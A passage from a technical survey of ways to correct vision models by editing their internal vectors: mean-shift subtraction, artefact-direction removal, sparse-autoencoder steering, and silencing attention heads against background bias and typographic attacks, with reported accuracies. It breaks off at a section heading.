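They justify not estimating μ_train by appealing to neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. The vectors of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out symmetrically. Under certain assumptions, including classes of equal size, theory predicts that the centre of this arrangement, μ_train, is zero.

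After adapting to 512 images of each kind of damage, NEO raised average accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, compared with 58.4% for the complete FOA. FOA's prompts improve as more images arrive, and its 66.3% came from a much longer run, so this result doesn't make NEO the better method in general. NEO's advantage is that it works almost immediately, gaining 1.5 points from a single image.

The average gain hides large differences between kinds of damage:

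| Damage | No adaptation | NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 32.6% | 58.2% |
| Fog | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Defocus blur | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| Changed brightness | 77.9% | 78.3% |

Nearly half of NEO's total improvement comes from images with reduced contrast. The average gain across all 15 kinds of damage is 3.6 points, but it falls to about 2 when reduced contrast is excluded. NEO did not reduce accuracy on any of the 15.

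To explain why one shift can help so many images, Murphy and colleagues split the effect of the damage into parts:

damaged vector = clean vector + shift shared by all images + shift shared by the class + remainder

For Gaussian noise, the damaged and clean vectors of the same image had an average cosine similarity of −0.44. Removing the shift shared by all images raised this to 0.51, and removing the class's shift as well raised it to 0.64. NEO's subtraction, which needs no clean images, reached 0.49, so most of the possible gain from removing a shared shift is available without the training data.

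Yet accuracy on Gaussian noise rose by only 0.7 points, possibly because subtracting μ_test changes the logits by −Wμ_test. If this product is about the same for every class, the ranking of the classes hardly changes, even when the vectors move much closer to the clean ones. For reduced contrast, the shift must have favoured some classes much more than others. A shift's effect on the logits is therefore a better measure of its usefulness than how closely the edited vectors resemble clean ones.

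The shared shift also carries over between classes. When Murphy and colleagues estimated it from images of one ImageNet class, accuracy on the other 999 rose by more than 3 points. That figure excludes the class used for the estimate, whose own average the method subtracts. If nearly all the new photographs showed gulls, μ_test would contain much of what identifies a gull, and subtracting it could make the gulls harder to recognize.

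For the original gull, neither method offers much, because waterbirds on land and landbirds on water need shifts in opposite directions.

Some later methods adapt the network before the final layer. In *Neutralizing Token Aggregation via Information Augmentation for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add learned biases to the class token in shallow layers to recover information that a network loses when it merges similar patches to save time. Like FOA, *FOZO* (2026) learns new input prompts without computing gradients. *SPeaR* (2026) steers the internal vectors at the boundaries between stages of the network without changing the weights.

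### Removing artefacts

Other work deals with artefacts, which are irrelevant objects or marks that appear mostly in one class. In photographs of skin, for example, sticking plasters may appear only next to harmless moles, so a network learns to treat a plaster as evidence against cancer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), a correction that needs no retraining.

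The engineer collects images with and without the artefact and estimates a direction v of length one that points from the second group to the first. Let m be the average internal vector of the images without it. P-ClArC replaces each vector a with

a′ = a − v(vᵀ(a − m))

This is directional ablation, except that the component along v is set to its average over clean images instead of zero. This can matter because zero may be an unusual value for the network, and the classifier's biases may depend on the usual value.

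P-ClArC assumes that clean images don't vary along v, in which case it leaves them almost unchanged. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that this assumption failed in the convolutional networks they tested. In one test, they added a green box to some training images of one artificial bird species and labeled those images as a second species. Clean images of the second species then had high values along the "green box" direction. Removing that direction from a ResNet-18 made it immune to the box, but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%.

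A poor estimate of v makes such damage more likely. Engineers often train a linear classifier to detect the artefact and use its weights as the direction. Bareeva and colleagues compared this with a method that, for a yes-or-no label, amounts to subtracting one group's average from the other's. They pasted artefacts into images and measured the cosine similarity between each estimate and the actual change in the network's vectors. For the green box, the difference between averages scored 0.824 and the classifier weights scored 0.101. For light reflections in skin photographs, the scores were 0.617 and 0.343. The direction that best separates two groups, which the classifier is trained to find, may differ from the direction in which the artefact moves an image's vector.

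Even an accurate direction may overlap with useful features. Pale skin and white patches produced high values along the "reflection" direction, but they may matter for a diagnosis. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to reduce such overlap by training the directions for different concepts to be at right angles. This can protect only the concepts the engineer included.

### Acting only when the artefact is present

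Bareeva and colleagues proposed a simpler way to protect clean images. Their method, R-ClArC, first runs the network normally and then applies the correction only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, that a detector finds the artefact, or that both are true.

They tested this on ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, using directions for plasters, skin markings and reflections. They ran one test on ordinary images without these artefacts and another with a reflection added to every image. The last column requires both conditions.

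| Network and test images | No correction | Always correct | Correct only if both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18, added reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, added reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, added reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

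The conditions prevented almost all the damage to clean images. They did much less for the images with reflections, and VGG16 lost most of the benefit of the correction. The detector seems to be the main problem, because the original mistake remains when it misses an artefact. When the predicted class alone triggered the correction, accuracy on images with reflections was higher for all three networks, at 59.5%, 47.7% and 65.7%.

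This approach suits an artefact that most images lack, but it suits a common background such as forest less well. If the engineer removes "forest" whenever the model predicts "landbird" and a detector finds trees, the edit would apply to the gull, but also to every correctly classified woodpecker in a forest. Images of birds on water would be left unchanged, while whether the woodpeckers are still classified correctly would depend on how cleanly the direction separates the forest from the bird.

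### The same corrections in a vision transformer

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, later applied P-ClArC and its conditional version to a ViT-B/16 and to convolutional networks. They added an artefact to some training images of one class in each of three medical datasets: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, and extra brightness. They then tested the networks on images from all classes with the artefact added. For the vision transformer, they modelled the artefacts at the last layer.

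| Artefact and images | ResNet-50, no correction | ResNet-50, P-ClArC | ViT-B/16, no correction | ViT-B/16, P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin | 28% | 59% | 27% | 30% |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | 62% | 92% | 42% | 43% |
| Brightness, chest X-rays | 44% | 76% | 25% | 32% |

P-ClArC recovered much of the lost accuracy in ResNet-50 but very little in the vision transformer. It didn't reduce the vision transformer's accuracy on clean images, which stayed at 81%, 93% and 80%. The conditional version gave nearly the same results, as one would expect with no loss of clean accuracy to prevent.

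Linear detectors trained on the network's last layer ranked images with an artefact above images without one almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97, 0.99 and 1.0. Being able to detect an artefact from a vector is evidently not enough to remove the artefact's influence on the prediction.

P-ClArC left clean accuracy unchanged, so the network still classifies clean images well. If an artefact only moved the last-layer vector along v, P-ClArC would undo that movement and return the image to roughly its clean state. Accuracy hardly recovered, so either the artefact also changes the vector in other ways or v was estimated badly. The artefact may move different images in different directions, or weaken the evidence about the disease before it reaches the last layer.

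Another of their methods, RR-ClArC, supports this explanation. It fine-tunes the weights so that small movements along v no longer affect the output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes RR-ClArC as generally better than P-ClArC. In the vision transformer, it eliminated the measured sensitivity to all three directions, but accuracy on images with the black circle rose only from 27% to 31%.

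Fine-tuning worked better when Pahde and colleagues supplied masks showing where the artefact was in each training image and penalised the network for responding to those pixels. Accuracy rose from 27% to 59% for the black circle and from 42% to 54% for the timestamp, while accuracy on clean images fell by 4 points and 1 point respectively.

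## Edits chosen for each image with sparse features

P-ClArC uses the same fixed direction for every image, which may be one reason it recovered so little accuracy in a vision transformer. Another approach is to separate each image's class token into parts and use those parts to choose the edit. For the gull, one part might represent grey wings and another bamboo. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) describes the class token as hard to separate because it mixes many visual attributes in one dense vector.

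### Training a sparse autoencoder on class tokens

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned features. It has many more features than the vector has dimensions, but only a few are active for any one image. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final class tokens of CLIP's image encoder. (The transcoder study described earlier is a separate paper.) For a class token x, the autoencoder computes

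c = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̃ = W_dec c + b

The offset b is learned and starts at the average class token. W_enc produces one number per feature, and TopK keeps the k numbers furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̃ is b plus a weighted sum of k directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̃‖², the squared distance between the token and its reconstruction. It needs images but no labels, and it doesn't change CLIP's weights.

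The autoencoders had 3,072 features, four times the 768 dimensions of the class token. Chatzoudis and colleagues set k, the number of features active per image, to 64 for ViT-B/32 and 256 for ViT-B/16. This limit favours learning directions that recur across many images, and some of these directions match recognisable attributes. In an autoencoder trained on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the images that most activated feature 511 showed birds with grey upper parts and white underparts. The feature was active in 29 of 30 photographs of western gulls and 23 of 30 photographs of mallards, but almost never in photographs of hummingbirds.

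### Visual Sparse Steering

The method that Chatzoudis and colleagues built on these autoencoders is called Visual Sparse Steering, or VS2. It has three steps:

1. Encode the class token x to find its active features c.
2. Multiply all the active features by a number γ greater than 1, decode the result and subtract the ordinary reconstruction. With D for the decoder, this gives v = D(γc) − D(c).
3. Add λv to x, where λ sets the strength, and rescale the sum to the original length of x.

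Neither the final normalisation nor CLIP's cosine score depends on the length of the vector, so at the last layer the rescaling can't change the predicted class. The first two steps do the work, and a short derivation shows what they amount to. The decoder is linear apart from the offset b, which cancels in the subtraction:

v = (γ − 1) W_dec c

Write ε = x̃ − x for the reconstruction error. Since W_dec c = x̃ − b = (x − b) + ε, the edited token before rescaling is

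x + λv = x + α(x − b) + αε, where α = λ(γ − 1)

If b is close to the average class token μ, the edit pushes each image further from the average image, plus an error term. To measure the error, Chatzoudis and colleagues use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU(x) = ‖ε‖² / ‖x − μ‖²

The error term has length α√FVU(x) × ‖x − μ‖. When FVU(x) is 0.25, the error term is half as long as the push away from the average. When FVU(x) is above 1, the average is closer to the token than the autoencoder's reconstruction is.

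The formula also shows that γ and λ affect the edit only through α. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, the best values were γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1, which give α = 1.05, so VS2 roughly doubles the distance between an image and b.

### What the autoencoder adds

Suppose the autoencoder were perfect, with ε = 0. The edited token would then be

x + α(x − b) = (1 + α) × (x − (α / (1 + α)) b)

The factor 1 + α changes only the length. With a perfect autoencoder and α = 1.05, VS2 would give the same prediction as subtracting 0.51b from every class token. That is a fixed steering vector, which does little more than change the bias of each class. VS2 would then apply the same edit to every image instead of tailoring it to each one, and the autoencoder would be unnecessary.

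The real autoencoder contributes its reconstruction error. VS2 amplifies only the part of the token that the active features capture, so the autoencoder acts as a filter, which helps if the part it leaves out is mostly noise and hurts if that part contains useful detail. Comparing VS2 with plain subtraction of the average would show whether the filtering helps, but Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report that comparison.

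Two other studies suggest that simple subtraction could account for much of the benefit. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, subtracted half the average image vector and half the average text vector, almost the same fraction as 0.51. They estimated the averages from 100 unlabelled examples. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.0% to 61.6% on ImageNet, but fell from 58.6% to 57.5% on Stanford Cars. The CIFAR-100 gain is smaller than VS2's, but the baseline was higher.

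Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, sorted unlabelled images into overlapping clusters and subtracted from each image a weighted mix of the cluster averages. Across ten datasets, this raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 64.59% to 67.01%. Accuracy was higher, at 68.35%, when they instead left the image vectors unchanged and lowered the scores of classes that CLIP predicted too often. Combining the two methods reached 68.72%. The 64.59% baseline matches a figure from an earlier paper, so part of each gain may come from other changes, such as averaging each image with its mirror image. Still, most of the improvement came from correcting the class biases.

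The derivation depends on b staying near the average, which training doesn't guarantee. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried 13 combinations of autoencoder size and k, and accuracy stayed between 64.10% and 64.61%. Yet the steering vectors from two of these autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14. Two accurate autoencoders with the same b couldn't produce such different vectors, so training probably moved b well away from the average in at least one of them.

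### Gains in accuracy

In the main tests, each dataset had its own autoencoder, trained on unlabelled images from that dataset. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | ViT-B/32, no edit | ViT-B/32, VS2 | ViT-B/16, no edit | ViT-B/16, VS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.52% (+3.45) | 63.96% | 68.08% (+4.12) |
| CUB-200 | 51.76% | 52.69% (+0.93) | 55.06% | 56.14% (+1.08) |
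| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64% | 58.14% (+1.50) | 61.08% | 62.92% (+1.84) |

VS2 helped in every case and added less than 0.1% to the computation. It raised the accuracy of the larger ViT-L/14 by 0.94 to 1.76 points. But on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, a baseline labelled "Ens", presumably an average over several sentences per class, reached 61.39% without VS2. Adding VS2 to it raised accuracy to 62.79%.

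Adding the steering vector to the original token worked much better than replacing the token with its reconstruction. Replacement reduced ViT-B/32's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 20.31 points. Based on the derivation, this may be because a reconstruction weights the image's deviation from b and the error equally, while VS2 with α = 1.05 weights the deviation by 2.05 and the error by 1.05.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy in some classes changed much more than the average. Accuracy on tractors rose from 55% to 80%, mostly because CLIP stopped mistaking them for lawn mowers, and accuracy on men rose from 53% to 74%, where the usual mistake was "boy". Changes in class biases would also produce this pattern, since a small shift in bias can change which of two similar classes the model picks. Other classes lost accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the largest losses as smaller than the largest gains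 but not negligible, and they don't count the predictions that were right before the edits and wrong afterward.

They also tested steering at more than one layer, using ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100:

| Layers steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.96% |
| 12 | 68.08% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.72% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.36% |

Steering the last three layers was worse than not steering. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that each change disturbs the layers after it and that these disturbances add up, which differs from the problem of an early edit fading. The experiment shows that repeating the edit is harmful, but it never steered layer 10 or 11 alone, so it doesn't show that either layer is a bad place for a single edit.

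VS2 amplifies every active feature, which is a weakness for the misclassified gull. If the autoencoder has one feature for grey wings and another for bamboo, VS2 amplifies both. To the extent that VS2 acts like a fixed shift, it also can't correct both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

### When the autoencoder meets unfamiliar images

A deployed system may receive images unlike those in the autoencoder's training data. To test this case, Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one autoencoder on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together and applied it to those datasets and six others.

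They also added a gate that switches steering off when the FVU of an image's class token is above a threshold, so that CLIP classifies the unedited token. They set the threshold without labels, from the FVU values of training images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The gated results below use the 99th percentile of those values. Coverage is the share of test images that VS2 edits when the gate is in use.

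| Dataset | No edit | Own autoencoder | Shared, no gate | Shared, gated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 27.69% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.09% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 54.80% | 45.78% | 51.92% | 6.97% |
| CUB-200 | 51.76% | 52.69% | 48.81% | 51.79% | 0.62% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 31.61% | 34.65% | 30.76% | 31.57% | 85.52% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53% | 80.95% | 79.72% | 78.76% | 23.82% |
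| Flower102 | 63.70% | 64.81% | 64.11% | 64.34% | 22.72% |
| Food101 | 80.72% | 81.20% | 81.06% | 80.70% | 0.89% |

Accuracy rose on every dataset when each had its own autoencoder. With the shared autoencoder, accuracy fell by about six points on both Aircraft and SUN. It also fell on CUB-200, even though the autoencoder's training data included that dataset. The average FVU on CUB-200 was about 1.93, compared with 0.21 on CIFAR-100. CUB-200 has far fewer training images than the other two datasets, so the autoencoder may have learned little about bird species.

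The gate prevented almost all the damage on Aircraft, SUN and CUB-200, mainly by leaving nearly every image unedited. It also reduced the gains on other datasets. On Caltech101, the gain fell from 1.19 points without the gate to 0.23 with it, and on Food101 the small gain disappeared.

The EuroSAT results show a more serious limitation. With a stricter threshold, the gate edited 54.2% of the satellite images and accuracy fell to 30.39%, below both the unedited model and ungated steering. For these images, a low FVU evidently didn't mean that steering would help. The gate measures how well the autoencoder reproduces a token, but steering can still move a well-reproduced token towards the wrong class.

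Two Tiny-ImageNet results in this experiment are inconsistent. Ungated steering reached 59.73% accuracy, while steering with the loosest gate edited 99.34% of images and reached 58.64%. Leaving 0.66% of images unedited can't change accuracy by 1.09 points, so the two results probably come from different settings.

### How much better could the choice of features be?

VS2 amplifies the features that matter most for reconstructing the token, which may not be the ones that distinguish the classes. To estimate how much a better choice could gain, Chatzoudis and colleagues designed a test called VS2++. For each test image, it uses DINOv2 to find the 50 most similar training images and splits them into a positive group, which shares one class label, and a negative group, which contains the rest. With c̄₊ and c̄₋ for the average features of the two groups, the steering vector is

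v = (γ − 1) W_dec (c̄₊ − c̄₋)

In the oracle version, the split uses the true labels of the similar images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16 rose from 63.96% to 85.40%, a gain of 21.44 points. The gains were 20.47 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 6.85 on CUB-200.

These figures measure the improvement that might be available if something could identify the right features. They don't show what VS2 alone can do for unlabelled images. A second network finds images that closely resemble the test image, and the oracle supplies their class labels, which together often come close to revealing the test image's own class.

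As a control without sparse features, Chatzoudis and colleagues subtracted the average CLIP vector of the negative group from that of the positive group and steered along the difference. The control reached 84.12% on CIFAR-100 and 84.07% on Tiny-ImageNet, where it beat VS2++ (81.55%). Most of the potential gain therefore comes from the labels and the similar images. When CLIP's own guesses replaced the true labels, VS2++ reached 79.14% on CIFAR-100 and the control reached 78.97%. Sparse features made a larger difference on CUB-200, where VS2++ reached 57.02% and the control reached only 53.95%, less than the unedited model.

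Labels can also improve the features during training. Chatzoudis and colleagues added a penalty that pulled each image's features towards the average for its class. With ViT-B/32, this raised VS2's accuracy from 64.52% to 70.64% on CIFAR-100, but only from 52.69% to 52.97% on CUB-200. A stronger penalty improved accuracy but worsened reconstruction, which is further evidence that reconstruction and classification need different features.

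### Removing chosen features

An engineer who knows what misleads the model can choose the features to change by hand. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on tokens from every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. To measure how precisely each feature controls the output, they first set that feature to a high value on all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is close to 1 if the feature moves all the probability to one word and close to 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words.

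In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested scored above 0.10, and about 100 controlled the output almost perfectly. One of them pushed nearly every image towards "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10–15% of features passed the threshold. In a LessWrong post also titled *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, the team writes that the metric has many flaws. The paper discusses one of them, which is that a feature can score well while promoting unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization".

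Joseph and colleagues then tried to remove known biases. They selected features that were more active on average in images with the irrelevant cue than in images without it, and set them to zero. On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 22.43% without any edit. When they chose the features to maximise overall and worst-group accuracy together, it reached 24.61% at best. When they allowed the other groups to lose up to 4 points, it rose to 36.6% with an edit at layer 5 (counting from 0), which still left nearly two thirds of the worst group misclassified. Removing random features made almost no difference, so the selected features do carry some of the bias.

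The 36.6% is also the best result from several layers and three autoencoders. At the same layer, the autoencoder trained on Waterbirds itself gave no improvement, at 22.43%, and the third gave 25.55%. Editing the last layer gave at most 23.83%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, before the network mixes them with others. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender and the cue was blond hair, editing a later layer worked best and raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 86.67%.

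The method suited typographic attacks better. Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary images with copies that had words added, then removed 495 features from the last layer. Accuracy under attack changed as follows. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that adds a learned token to the text description of each class.

| Test set | No defence | Features removed | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
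| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. After the last layer, only the class token can affect CLIP's prediction, so an edit to that layer's output must have worked through the class token, even if it also changed the patches. The result is therefore unusually relevant to one-token correction. Written words may be easier to separate from an object than a background is, because the words have little to do with what the object looks like.

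### Seeing what a feature represents

An engineer needs to know what a feature represents before removing it. The images that activate it most can be misleading. A feature that is active for gulls in forests might represent the trees, the bird's white breast or the contrast between them. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) make such differences visible by changing the feature and turning the result back into an image.

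They used DINOv3 and a decoder that reconstructs an image from its patch tokens. The decoder doesn't take the class token as input, so editing that token directly would change nothing in the picture. Instead, Gu and colleagues change a class-token feature by steering the patches that feed it. They use two autoencoders, one with 4,096 features for the final class token and another with 16,384 for the patch tokens one layer earlier. Let y be the activation of the class-token feature, hₚ the token of patch p, zₚₖ the activation of patch feature k, and wₖ that feature's direction. The procedure is:

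1. Compute gₚ, the gradient of y with respect to hₚ, which gives the direction in which a small change to the patch would raise y fastest. Keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the total gradient length.
2. Compute the sensitivity qₚₖ = gₚ · wₖ for each patch feature, and score the feature by adding up |zₚₖ qₚₖ| over the chosen patches. A high score requires the feature to be both present in the image and influential.
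3. Keep the highest-scoring features, add up their directions weighted by qₚₖ, and move each chosen patch along the result.
4. Run the last layer and decode the patches into an image.

In one bird photograph, raising a class-token feature gradually changed the neck from brown to grey with black spots. Raising another feature produced taller, brighter headlights in several photographs of cars.

To check that the reconstructed images showed the intended feature, Gu and colleagues fed them back into DINOv3. The class-token feature had moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases, and it rose with every increase in steering strength in 73.9%. Moving the patches along the plain gradient was less reliable. At a moderate strength, it raised the feature by 342.5 inside the network, but in the reconstructed image the feature was 18.5 lower than without steering. Steering through 256 patch features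 raised it by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 in the reconstructed image. The plain gradient seems to push patches into states that don't correspond to a realistic image.

The method also shows which patch features contribute to a class-token feature. Gu and colleagues broke down three class-token features in detail, and the same patch feature contributed most to all three. It was most active on the background, away from the bird. They interpret it as a signal that an object is present elsewhere in the image. If the bird classifier used a similar signal, an engineer who removed every feature active on the bamboo patches could also remove evidence that the photograph contains a bird.

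Gu and colleagues don't use their method to correct misclassified images. The engineer could use it to check whether a suspected "forest" feature changes the trees or the gull, but the edit it displays is made to the patches. Subtracting the same feature directly from the class token could affect the prediction differently, because changing the patches also changes other class-token features.

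## Blocking what attention heads write to the class token

Subtracting "forest" from the class token deals with misleading information after it has arrived. An engineer can instead cut the route by which it arrives. In each layer, the attention step adds the outputs of several attention heads to the class token. With 12 heads, the addition is

a = h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂

If only heads 3 and 7 write information about the forest to the class token, the engineer can replace h₃ and h₇ with zero, or with their averages over many images, and leave the other ten heads alone. This removes everything the two heads would have added for that image, so the engineer doesn't need to estimate a forest direction. But the engineer has to find the right heads, and loses any useful information they add.

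### Heads that carry the background

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits CLIP's image vector into the contributions of the model's layers and attention heads. Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so sentences can describe it.

Most of the image vector came directly from the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in ViT-L. Replacing all the feed-forward terms with their averages lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%, and doing the same to all the earlier attention terms also made little difference.

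To label a head, Gandelsman and colleagues started with 3,498 sentences describing images. They picked the sentence whose direction captured the most variation in the head's output, removed that direction and repeated the search. For one head, the top sentences all named places, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert". For another, they named letters of the alphabet. Some heads had no clear role.

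They then replaced the contribution of each head labelled as encoding location with its average and tested CLIP on Waterbirds. As a control, they did the same five times with ten random heads and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Heads averaged out | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
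| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The location heads clearly matter, although in ViT-L a lucky random choice of heads achieved two fifths of the gain. The worst group in ViT-B and ViT-L was landbirds on water. For waterbirds on land, the gull's group, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 81.6% in ViT-B and from 66.2% to 77.8% in ViT-L. In ViT-H it reached only 43.3%, so most waterbirds on land were still misclassified.

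In this early version of the method, Gandelsman and colleagues change the sum only after the network has finished running, so later layers never respond to the missing contribution. This edits the final class token, but the edit depends on which head supplied which part as well as on the token's value, so two images with the same final token could receive different edits.

Removing background heads can lower accuracy for birds in their usual surroundings. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) applied a similar correction to several networks. In CLIP, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.6% for waterbirds on land and from 53.4% to 74.4% for landbirds on water. But accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. If 95% of birds appeared on their usual background, as in the Waterbirds training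 set, accuracy would fall by about 9 points for waterbirds and 8 for landbirds. DINOv2 relied less on the background to begin with, and no group changed by more than 1.4 points.

Labelling heads by hand is slow and sometimes inconclusive. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares birds on mismatched backgrounds that CLIP misclassifies with those it classifies correctly. Heads that contribute much more to the decision in the misclassified set are suspects. This method raised worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 from 44.5% to 74.6%, compared with 61.8% for the hand-labelled heads. Silencing heads accounts for only part of the gain, because the method also amplifies bird features in other heads, which Yeo and colleagues found helped more. A small trained adapter did better, at 83.7%.

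Some of the suspect heads seem to encode the link between a background and a kind of bird more than the background itself. Silencing them reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much less than silencing the heads most important for naming it. An engineer might therefore be able to weaken the link from forest to "landbird" without stopping the model from recognising a forest.

### How written words reach the class token

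As with sparse features, written words are a more promising target than backgrounds. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) defends against typographic attacks by switching off attention heads during the forward pass, so that later layers work with the changed class token.

They first placed wrong class names at random positions on photographs from ImageNet-100. Then they trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer of several CLIP models, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually, but accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while feed-forward steps tended to lower it.

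To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and added words to the bottom two rows of patches. They scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to patches that fell on the words:

T = Σ_images (attention to text patches / attention to all patches)

In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers with these heads.

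A high score doesn't prove that a head carries text, since a head that always favours the bottom of the picture would score well too. Dyslexify therefore uses the score only to decide which heads to try first:

1. Take the highest-scoring head not yet tried and silence it along with those already chosen, for the class token only.
2. If accuracy on images with added words doesn't improve, skip this head.
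3. If it does improve, check accuracy on ordinary images. Stop if this has dropped by one percentage point or more from the original model's accuracy. Otherwise, add the head to the chosen set.
4. Repeat until the accuracy limit or ten consecutive skips end the search.

The number of heads the search chose ranged from 8 of 144 in ViT-B to 29 of 288 in ViT-L, which had the highest share (10.1%). The patch tokens still receive the output of every head.

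### Moving attention between the token and the patches

Hufe and colleagues also tested what the chosen heads do without silencing them. In each of these heads, they set the class token's attention to itself to a number α between 0 and 1, and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the remainder. With wⱼ for the original weight on token j, the new weights are

weight on the class token = α

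weight on patch j = (1 − α) × wⱼ / Σ_patches w

The head copies only from the class token when α is 1 and only from the patches when α is 0. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. Since the test changes only where these heads get their information, the result is good evidence that they carry words from the patches to the class token.

The network already makes a similar adjustment by itself. In the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, the class token puts more weight on the patches when the image contains text, and otherwise appears to serve as an attention sink. The total weight on the patches separated images with added words from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.887. Some of the ordinary images with high values contained watermarks or copyright notices, which suggests that the head responds to text already in the image as well as to added words.

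### Gains against typographic attacks

The table compares Dyslexify with a much simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues tested, in which a text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them before CLIP receives the image. The last column shows how Dyslexify changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images, in percentage points.

| CLIP model | Words added, no defence | Dyslexify | Words blurred | Ordinary images, Dyslexify |
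|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94% | 66.84% | 68.52% | +0.64 |
| ViT-L | 51.90% | 72.22% | 75.12% | −0.24 |
| ViT-H | 54.08% | 75.34% | 79.98% | −0.34 |
| ViT-G | 46.70% | 68.76% | 79.56% | −0.66 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90% | 78.64% | 80.84% | −0.34 |

Dyslexify's largest gain was 22.06 points, in ViT-G. On two other datasets, most losses on ordinary images were below one point, but ViT-L lost 1.74 points on Aircraft and 1.17 on Food-101. The search applies its one-point limit only to the dataset it uses, so an engineer would need to check the losses on other datasets separately.

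Blurring was more accurate under attack for every model, and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 0.3 points. But it has to run the text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the search is finished. The search took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L on one modern graphics processor, though Hufe and colleagues report that it finds nearly the same heads with a much smaller sample of images.

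The defence also worked on real photographs of objects with handwritten notes attached. ViT-B gained 12.0 points on RTA-100, 14.5 on PAINT and 31.1 on the set from Materzyńska and colleagues. Removing sparse features from the last layer had gained 6, 4 and 25 points on the same sets, though in a different CLIP model. In ViT-L, Dyslexify beat Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%). It did much worse on the Materzyńska set (60.6% against 82.8%), but that set has only 180 images.

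Silencing these heads makes CLIP worse at reading, as intended. On a word-recognition test, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of candidate words. A model altered this way is therefore a poor choice for sorting product packaging or road signs.

### Skin cancer and untested attackers

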